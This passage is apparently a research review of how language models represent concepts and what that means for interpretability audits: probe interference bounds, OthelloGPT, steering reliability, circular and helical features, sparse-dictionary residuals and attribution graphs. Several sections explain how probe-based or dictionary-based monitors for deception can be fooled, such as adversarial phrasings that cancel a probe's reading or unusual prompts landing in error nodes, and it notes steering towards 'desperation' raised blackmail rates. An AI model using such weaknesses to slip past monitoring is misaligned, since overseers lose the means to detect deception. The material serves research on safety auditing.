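- With linear reading, about k² log m are enough, and no arrangement of directions can manage with fewer than about (k²/log k) log(m/k).

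For a million features with 100 active, the first formula gives about 900, and the two formulas for linear reading give about 140,000 and 20,000. These figures leave out constant factors and the effect of ε, so they show how the requirement grows better than they show its size. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the requirement for non-linear reading and roughly quadruples it for linear reading. The total number of features matters much less because it enters only through a logarithm.

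The k² comes from interference. A probe picks up every other active feature in proportion to the overlap between the probe and that feature's direction. If 100 other features are active at full strength and, in the worst case, all shift the reading in the same direction, keeping the total error under 0.1 limits each overlap to 0.1/100, or 0.001. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so overlaps of 0.001 require about a million dimensions, and keeping every pair within the limit requires more. Doubling the number of active features halves the allowed overlap, which quadruples the number of dimensions needed.

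Arranging the features differently would not help much. Garg and colleagues prove that if the layer has too few dimensions, at least one probe must overlap by more than ε/k with 2k or more other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so when k such features are active together, the error exceeds ε.

A non-linear reader avoids this problem by solving for all the features at once. It searches for the combination with the smallest total strength that adds up to exactly the observed activation, and so attributes the interference to the features that cause it. But an auditor using this method would need a complete dictionary, with the directions of all m features, whereas an auditor using a probe would not.

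Suppose a linear probe is used to detect a dangerous concept in a layer with 10,000 dimensions, where overlaps are typically about 0.01 in size. The concept and 100 other features are all present at full strength. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel and leave an error of around 0.1 (√100 × 0.01), so the probe reads close to 1 and looks reliable in testing. But if all 100 overlaps are −0.01, the reading drops to 0, the same as when the concept is absent and nothing interferes. Among a million random directions, about 160,000 overlap with a given one by −0.01 or less, so there are plenty of features that could make up such a combination.

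Lowering the alarm threshold would catch some of these cases but also cause false alarms, since 100 overlaps of +0.01 add up to a reading of 1 when the concept is absent. Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound also holds for on-or-off features and probes with a threshold, and that adding an offset and a function such as a ReLU doesn't remove it.

A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a probe never fails. Ordinary text may never contain the worst combinations of features, but an attacker who tries thousands of phrasings is in effect searching for them. The theorem, however, is about reading all the features at once. It shows that some probe must fail if the layer is too small, but not necessarily the one the auditor cares about, because training may give important features directions with less interference than random directions would have. There is also pressure during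 training to reduce this interference, because a neuron in the next layer reads the activation much as a linear probe does, and the same interference can cause errors in both.

### The Othello board

A small network trained on the board game Othello provides some of the clearest evidence for linear representation, although it first looked like evidence against it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of the mover's own. The network, OthelloGPT, learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves alone, without being given any information about the board.

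*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained probes on the activations of a network trained on Othello games, to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and small non-linear ones did well, which suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then tried linear probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than for its colour.

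| Probe | Concepts | Accuracy before the first layer | Accuracy in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62% | 74–75% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63% | 89–99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 91% | 95–99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game scores 62%. A linear probe for black fails because black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the direction that represents black reverses with every move. The probe can still find the empty squares, which make up about half the board on average over a whole game. If it recognised all of those and guessed the colours of the rest, it would score roughly 75%, close to the actual result.

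The network also uses these directions to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues flipped one disc in the network's representation of each of 1,000 positions by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.7 without the edit to 0.10 with it. An earlier, more complicated editing method based on non-linear probes averaged 0.12 errors.

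The board representation only partly explains how the network finds legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed them in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses simpler shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty. An auditor who examined only the board representation would miss any such shortcuts.

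The Othello result shows that a linear probe may fail only because the researcher asked for the wrong concept. The network used a pair of categories that suited its task better than "black" and "white", the obvious pair for a person watching the game. An auditor may not know what the right concept is. Othello has simple rules and few plausible alternatives to try, but someone looking for deception has many more, and the model may use categories that nobody has thought of.

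Running a non-linear probe as well partly checks whether the network represents a concept in a form that a linear probe misses. In the Othello network, non-linear probes for black and white did much better than linear ones, a sign that the information was there in some other form. But a flexible enough probe can work out a concept that the network itself never computes.

Whether a representation is linear also depends on the quantity someone chooses to measure. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity, with a neuron that tracks the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron's activation is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of distance squared, the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

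Evidence from language models covers a much wider range of concepts. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, the latitude and longitude of places, and a tendency to refuse requests. They also list exceptions, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied two language models and found that relations such as country and capital tend to be linear when the paired terms often appear together in the training data, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, do not. If that holds beyond factual relations, the rare concepts that auditors most want to find may be among the least likely to be represented linearly.

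### When steering fails

Steering is much less dependable in language models than in Othello models. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that steering vectors have substantial limitations even on the kind of input they came from. For some concepts, spurious biases explain much of why steering works better on some inputs than on others. Vectors often still worked on new kinds of prompt, but for several concepts a reasonable change of wording stopped them from working.

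Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated what makes steering vectors unreliable, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun computed each steering vector from pairs of prompts, one showing the behaviour and one not, by subtracting one activation from the other in each pair and averaging the differences. Steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the average difference. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

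*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a workshop paper, compares seven ways of writing the prompts used to produce steering vectors. The vectors from all seven had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. They often pointed in different directions, yet none of the seven clearly outperformed the others. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the one direction the model uses for a concept.

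A failed steering attempt also doesn't show that the concept isn't linear. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed attempts into four types. In the most common type, the activation pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper takes to mean that the model did not encode the concept for that prompt at all. This type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the setting. In another 10% to 27% of failures, the activation was highly sensitive to small disturbances, and steering had almost no effect.

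This complicates the experiment in which researchers strengthen a model's belief that it is safe to misbehave. Even if they have found the right variable, steering may fail on those particular inputs, so they would need to show that the same vector reliably changes the model's behaviour in similar situations.

### What would count as evidence against it

One clear counterexample refutes the claim that all features are linear. The weaker claim, that some features are linear, is much harder to test. Lee and colleagues argue that whenever a concept turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that the claim never covered that concept. They question whether a claim so hard to refute should be called a hypothesis, even though 447 papers used the term in 2025 alone.

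The Othello result differs from a rescue of this kind, even though the researchers replaced a concept that failed with one that worked. The new concept implied that pushing the activations towards "mine" would change the network's moves to match, and this prediction could have been wrong. An auditor who redefines a concept after a failed probe needs a similar test.

Results for one concept also carry over poorly to other settings. GloVe, a set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on one test of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Researchers can also use the same name for different concepts. "Gender" in Park and colleagues' work means the difference between words such as "king" and "queen", while in Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet it means gender bias in whole sentences. Each new model also has a new activation space, so researchers have to check the old results again.

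Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim of linearity name its model, layer, concept and dataset, and specify whether the concept is merely readable from the activations or whether the model uses it. Their definition of readability requires a linear function of the activation whose average error on the dataset is below a stated tolerance. Their definition of use requires that a specified change to the representation produce the matching change in the model's output. The Othello claim easily meets both requirements. From the middle layers of OthelloGPT on, a linear probe reads "mine", "yours" and "empty" with at least 99% accuracy on games of legal moves, and editing those directions changes the predicted moves.

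Because the definition uses an average, it is too lenient for the absence argument. A probe can meet a 1% tolerance even if all its errors fall on the few inputs where the model is deceiving someone.

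## Concepts that are not single directions

Researchers have found several counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis. Most are features for quantities with a natural order, such as dates, numbers and positions in a text.

### Days of the week

The days of the week repeat, so a circle suits them better than a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that some language models arrange them in a circle, in order from Monday to Sunday (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

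The table gives each day's score along two directions when the days are placed on a circle of radius one. Monday is at (1, 0), and each later day is a seventh of a turn further round. The first direction runs from the centre through Monday, and the second is tilted about 13 degrees towards Tuesday.

| Day | Line through Monday | Tilted line |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
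| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.78 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.43 |

On the first line, Tuesday and Sunday both score cos(2π/7), or about 0.62, so this direction doesn't distinguish them. A threshold of 0.8 still separates Monday from the other days, so a linear probe for "Monday" would work. On the tilted line, every day has a different score, but the days are out of order, with Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

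When the days of the week are represented as points on a circle, no single steering vector can move every day forward by one, because that takes a rotation. For example, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday should give Friday, but the result points about a third of the way back from Thursday towards Wednesday.

Any two ordinary features also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for features that really have two dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A place's latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and different dog breeds could be parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are active together and depend on each other, since knowing one leaves at most two possible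 values for the other. Real activations never fit the definition exactly, so the researchers measured how closely each candidate fit it.

Researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidates for concepts that are not single directions. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this produced circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility out of 1,000. The researchers found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and they don't know whether more exist.

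The researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that started with the new day. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly despite having the circle, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

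### Numbers and line lengths

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized models add numbers below 100. The models represent a number *a* as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. They fit the activation as a weighted sum of nine terms: *a*, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The straight part follows the number's size, the circle with period 2 separates odd from even, and the circle with period 10 tracks the last digit.

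Numbers on a circle can be added by turning, as on a clock face. On a circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving a model one addition problem and inserting the helix's approximation of the activation for the first number in a second problem. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the second problem's answer. In GPT-J, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial that also had nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result doesn't come merely from having nine adjustable terms.

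The helix is probably not the whole representation. On three other tasks, including division and multiplication by 1.5, it did worse than a simple summary of the directions in which the activations vary most. The researchers also could not isolate the exact step that combines two helices into a third.

A linear probe can accurately read a quantity even when the model represents it along a curve rather than a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, the model must track how many characters it has used on the current line. A linear probe trained on an early layer explained 98.5% of the variation in this count. But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation.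 Replacing only the part of an activation in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

One dimension would be too few, because with 150 counts along a straight line, either the largest values become enormous or neighbouring counts are so close that noise blurs them together. A curve can keep neighbours apart while all the activations stay about the same size.

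The model must also detect when the count is just below the line's width. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product of the count and width representations then peaks as the end of the line approaches. If each quantity were represented by a single number, their product would keep growing instead of peaking.

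The final decision about whether the next word fits on the line is close to linear. The model represents the space left and the word's length in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Ten dictionary latents together cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts, so one curved feature can take up many dictionary entries. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports latents with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models, and finds that automatic labels often do not mention their role in counting.

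### Positions stored by size

All these shapes fit inside a subspace of a few dimensions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a more awkward case in gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. The networks were trained to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest ones represented each token as a direction and its position in the sequence by the length of the vector in that direction.

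Suppose a network stores two-token sequences of A and B, with A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1). It stores the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of that:

| Sequence | Activation | Is the second token A? |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | Yes |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | No |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | Yes |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | No |

All four points lie on one line, and "yes" and "no" alternate along it, so no linear probe can detect whether the second token is A. To find out, one has to identify the larger token, subtract it and examine what is left. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each token has to be peeled off to reach the next.

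In networks with 64 units, edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position never produced the intended sequence, while edits based on size succeeded 87% of the time. The networks probably use this size-based "onion" encoding because they lack room for a separate direction for every token at every position. That would take nearly 300 directions, whereas the onion encoding needs only 30.

Linear and non-linear probes both failed to read the whole sequence at once, and only probes that read and removed one token at a time succeeded. Running a non-linear probe alongside a linear one, a useful check in the Othello case, would therefore not have helped here.

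Networks with 1,024 units did store each position in its own subspace. Edits based on magnitude still worked on them 94% of the time, so a successful non-linear edit doesn't prove that the representation is non-linear. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could also learn onion representations, since they have far more features than dimensions, but they did not test any transformers.

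### Refusal and emotions

Refusal undermines the idea of one direction per concept, even though each direction involved works as an ordinary linear feature. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, control refusal in models from three families. Removing one direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were perpendicular. The paper also reports several directions that barely affected one another, which suggests that refusal involves more than one mechanism. A monitor that followed only one direction could miss changes in the others.

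Everyday concepts also overlap. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions for 32 pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, three dimensions captured more than a third of the variation among these directions. They would have captured 9% if all 32 had been perpendicular. Steering along one direction shifted the model's ratings on others in proportion to their overlap. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that auditing could become simpler if many safety-relevant concepts, such as true and false or safe and dangerous, share a small subspace. The same overlap would make it harder to change one of those concepts alone.

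Language models may represent emotions on a curved surface. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes activations that Llama 3.1 8B produced while reading short stories. The researchers saved the activation at the end of each sentence and fitted a surface to them. As the mood of a story changed, the activations moved along the surface. The layout of six basic emotions on the surface resembled a standard map from psychology, which arranges emotions by how pleasant and how energetic they are. The post reports no test of whether moving an activation along the surface changes the model's behaviour, so the evidence is weaker than for weekdays or numbers.

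### Widening the definition

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that most of these features are still linear in the sense that matters. The circle of weekdays lies in a flat plane, and two linear probes can read its two coordinates. Engels and colleagues agree, and offer a wider hypothesis in which an activation is still a sum of features:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into its own subspace of the activation space. For weekdays, f holds the two coordinates on the circle. If every list has only one entry, this is the original hypothesis. The subspaces must be nearly perpendicular to one another, so superposition works much as before. Each feature must also be irreducible.

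According to Csordás and colleagues, Chris Olah has also argued that linearity matters more than whether a feature has only one dimension. On this view, the circles, the helix and the line-length curve refine the linear representation hypothesis without overturning it. Linear tools also remain useful, since Engels and colleagues found the circles with SAEs, which assume that features are single directions.

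An auditor has more work to do under the wider hypothesis, because they have to find the whole subspace and then work out what the positions in it mean. For example, a weekday is represented as an angle, which is not a linear function of the two coordinates. The definition also needs to limit the number of dimensions, because the entire activation space is a subspace that contains every concept. Requiring the subspace to be "low-dimensional" and "irreducible" provides a limit, but both are matters of degree in practice.

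Onion representations don't fit even the wider definition, because all the positions share the same subspace. To include them, researchers would have to allow non-linear maps from activations to features.

### Too strict or too permissive

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens if researchers allow any such map in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher translates the activation into new variables, one of which is supposed to match a step in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces that variable's value with its value from another input, translates the variables back into an activation and lets the network finish. If the output keeps matching what the algorithm would produce after the same swap, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

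Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no restriction on the translation, this test can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. Their proof has four further conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activation.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

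Because every input has its own activation, a flexible enough translation can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from its activation, supply the value that the algorithm would have computed, and convert that value back into an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the translation performed.

In practice too, a non-linear translation can match a model's activations to an algorithm for a task the model cannot do. One test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names. In a model with 410 million parameters, a non-linear translation scored almost perfectly throughout training, even when the weights were still random, although the model only began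 to manage the task after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear translations followed the model's ability much more closely and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

Researchers who allow only linear translations will miss real mechanisms, as happened with the 64-unit networks that could repeat their sequences, while those who allow any translation can find a mechanism in a network that has learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a translation's accuracy against its complexity, and advise deciding case by case. Even linear translations are not entirely reliable, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

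Testing on new examples provides a partial check. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear translations scored low on names that had not appeared in the training examples. The evidence for the helix is much stronger than a flexible translation could provide, because the helix has only nine terms, also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, and failed when the researchers shuffled the numbers. An auditor who claims to have found a curved "deception" feature should provide similar controls, including a test on a network with random weights.

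### Safety-relevant concepts

The evidence so far suggests that most of the concepts auditors care about are represented linearly. Besides truthfulness and refusal, Lee and colleagues list deception and sycophancy as linear, and none of the exceptions they list is a safety concept. Refusal comes closest to an exception because it occupies a cone with several dimensions, though each direction in the cone still works linearly. Emotions could matter too, since steering Claude towards "desperation" made blackmail more likely.

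This evidence doesn't establish that deception is a single direction. Researchers have mostly looked for directions, and in the line-length study a linear probe scored 98.5% on a quantity that the model represents as a curve.

A safety concept that a model represents along a curve could badly mislead a monitor. Suppose, for illustration, that different kinds of deception lay on a circle like the days of the week, with honest text at the centre. A probe trained on the "Monday" kind would give the "Thursday" kind a score of −0.90, below the zero it gives honest text. Training on every kind at once wouldn't help, because their average is the centre of the circle, where honest text also lies. The probe could work only if all the kinds also shared some other direction. Engels and colleagues found that weekdays do share one, because their circle is a slice of a cone whose extra direction represents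 how strongly any weekday is present.

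## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

Even if every concept in a model were a direction, a dictionary might not contain them all. The residual, the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, is one sign of what is missing. Researchers can measure its size on any text, but they don't yet know what it consists of, and some call it the model's "dark matter".

### Measuring the shortfall

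The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained. It compares the residual with the centred activation, which is the activation x minus its average x̄ over many texts:

unexplained fraction = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the average activation. A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance therefore scores 0.2. Because the score is a ratio of squared lengths, the residual's length is typically √0.2, or about 45%, of the centred activation's length.

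A rare concept that contributes 0.1% of the variance can lie wholly inside that residual and make up only 0.5% of the residual's variance. Many contribute far less. A concept's contribution is roughly the share of tokens on which it is present, multiplied by its squared strength there. If a concept is present on one token in a million and supplies a tenth of the typical squared length on that token, a dictionary could omit 10,000 such concepts and lose only 0.1 percentage points of explained variance.

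Another measure is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Unlike variance, this ignores errors that later layers don't use. Researchers often compare the increase in loss (the model's average prediction error) with the increase from setting the activation to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that zeroing raises the loss so much that even a poor dictionary scores well. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 12, for example, a dictionary that "recovered" 98.2% of that increase would still leave the loss at 2.18.

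Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but they prefer to measure how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss. By that measure, putting the reconstruction into GPT-4 reduced it to the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The two figures differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in compute.

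Both versions average over ordinary text, so a concept that matters on one token in a million hardly affects them either. A good score also doesn't show that the latents are the right ones. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found that directions mostly far from the true features gave nearly perfect reconstructions of synthetic data.

### Two large dictionaries from 2024

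Many of the latents that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of its 34 million latents working. If only working latents are counted, the largest dictionary was at best about 1% complete by Amodei's estimate, rather than 3%.

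To test coverage, the researchers prompted Claude 3 Sonnet with a concept's name and had Claude label the five most active latents. A person then judged whether any label specifically identified the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. Templeton and colleagues checked this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents for a 50% chance of having its own.

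Information without a dedicated latent isn't always in the residual. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An auditor could still miss a dangerous concept represented this way, because neither label would look alarming.

Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. Their SAEs keep only the k most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero. With better training methods, only 7% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead. They also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the unexplained fraction from k and the total number of latents n:

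exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With 128 active latents, the formula gives:

| Latents in dictionary | Part that shrinks with size | Part that does not | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| 1 million | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 16 million | 5% | 18% | 23% |
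| 1 billion | 2% | 18% | 20% |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the trained dictionaries. Allowing more active latents lowers the constant part only slowly, from 20% with 32 to 17% with 256.

Gao and colleagues were unsure whether there would be a constant term, but similar formulas fit much better with one. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise. But the constant can't hold for dictionaries of unlimited size because, as they note, an infinitely large dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent. Nobody would learn anything from such a dictionary, since it would only list the activations.

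Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of a leading model's concepts may need billions or trillions of features.

### The structure of the residual

If a dictionary had captured everything linear in the activations, nobody could predict much of the residual with a linear function of the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they often could. They studied published dictionaries for three open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. For each dictionary they fitted a matrix B so that Bx came as close as possible to the residual. This splits an activation into three parts:

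x = x̂ + Bx + e

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, Bx is the linear part of the residual, and e is the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. On activations not used for fitting, the linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the dictionary. They take this to mean that SAEs largely miss some sizeable subspaces of the activations. The reconstructed vectors were also about 10% too short, but this explained only part of the linear error.

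As dictionaries grew, with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear part of the unexplained variance shrank in the middle layers, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. Suppose each part starts at 10% of the activation's variance, and the dictionary explains the other 80%. If a larger dictionary halves the linear part, the unexplained fraction falls to 15%, and two-thirds of it is now nonlinear. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat with dictionary size, although there were too few dictionaries to measure this well. Larger dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

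Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The nonlinear part therefore probably contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find, but both differences are small.

Some of the nonlinear error may come from the SAE. Rearranging the equation shows that, apart from its sign, e is also the part of the reconstruction that no linear function of x can predict. An encoder that chooses the wrong latents could produce such an error even if the model contained only ordinary linear features. To test this, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of the same directions. The total unexplained fraction fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part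 barely changed, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause, though the dictionary's directions could still be wrong.

The residual affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of it back to the reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. Wes Gurnee had earlier found that SAE errors harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found no such gap when the random changes followed the difference between two real activations. SAE errors are thus about as harmful as other changes along directions in which real activations vary, but this doesn't show whether those directions represent concepts.

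### Curved features and wasted latents

Curved features, such as the count of characters in a line, can take up many latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how this would affect larger dictionaries. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), so frequencies fall off faster when α is larger. They also assume that giving a feature n latents reduces its error in proportion to n^−β. When β is small, each added latent reduces the error only slightly, but the error keeps falling over many latents.

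If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N, its number of latents. If β is smaller, latents accumulate on the most common features, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, yet a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

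Real dictionaries may avoid this problem. SAEs trained on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, could keep making small gains by using thousands of latents. But when the distance varied, as it would if a feature could be present more or less strongly, the gains stopped after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this second case more realistic. They also looked at trained dictionaries, where latents spread along a curve should point in similar directions to their neighbours. They found few such closely aligned pairs in dictionaries for a Gemma 2 model. They found many for an image-recognition network, but some may have been duplicates. Nobody knows α or β for a real model, so the question remains open.

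If curved features do waste latents, they mainly harm the representation of other concepts. The SAE can approximate the curve, but rare features stay in the reconstruction error because the latents that could have represented them are used for the curve instead. Larger dictionaries would still capture more of these rare features, but fewer than their size suggests.

### Attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activation at one layer but not how the model computed it. Besides its attention heads, a transformer has blocks of neurons that process each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced these blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse latents trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs. They used the latents to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its next token on a particular prompt.

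| Model | Latents | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Errors in one layer feed into the next, so even an 11.5% error has a large effect. When every block of neurons was replaced, the small model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence.

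Ameisen and colleagues build a graph for a single prompt and add the missing part of each output back as an "error node". The graph then reproduces the model's output exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace what caused them. They also take attention from the original model, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. That figure is the researchers' rough judgement, and some of the failures were due to attention rather than to the dictionary's reconstruction error. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

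Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They point out that the prompt was very unusual and that the transcoder would do better on typical text. Attackers choose unusual prompts on purpose, so a monitor built on these latents may have its worst coverage during an attack.

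Reducing the error further wouldn't guarantee a correct account. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model with a known mechanism and found that a transcoder could match the model's behaviour while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this because the shorter account needs fewer active latents.

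Dictionaries for newer models still leave a residual. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for Google's Gemma 3 4B of 0.28 with 32 active latents and 0.22 with 128, using a dictionary of 8,192 latents and image captions as text. The paper treats these errors as small enough to support the assumption that activations are sparse. That is reasonable for a claim about most of the activation, but an auditor who wants to rule out a rare concept needs much stronger evidence. Low error also may not identify the most useful dictionary. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes a dictionary that left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained in a model trained on astronomical images, but found that this score did not predict which dictionaries would work for steering.

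### Missing concepts or another kind of structure

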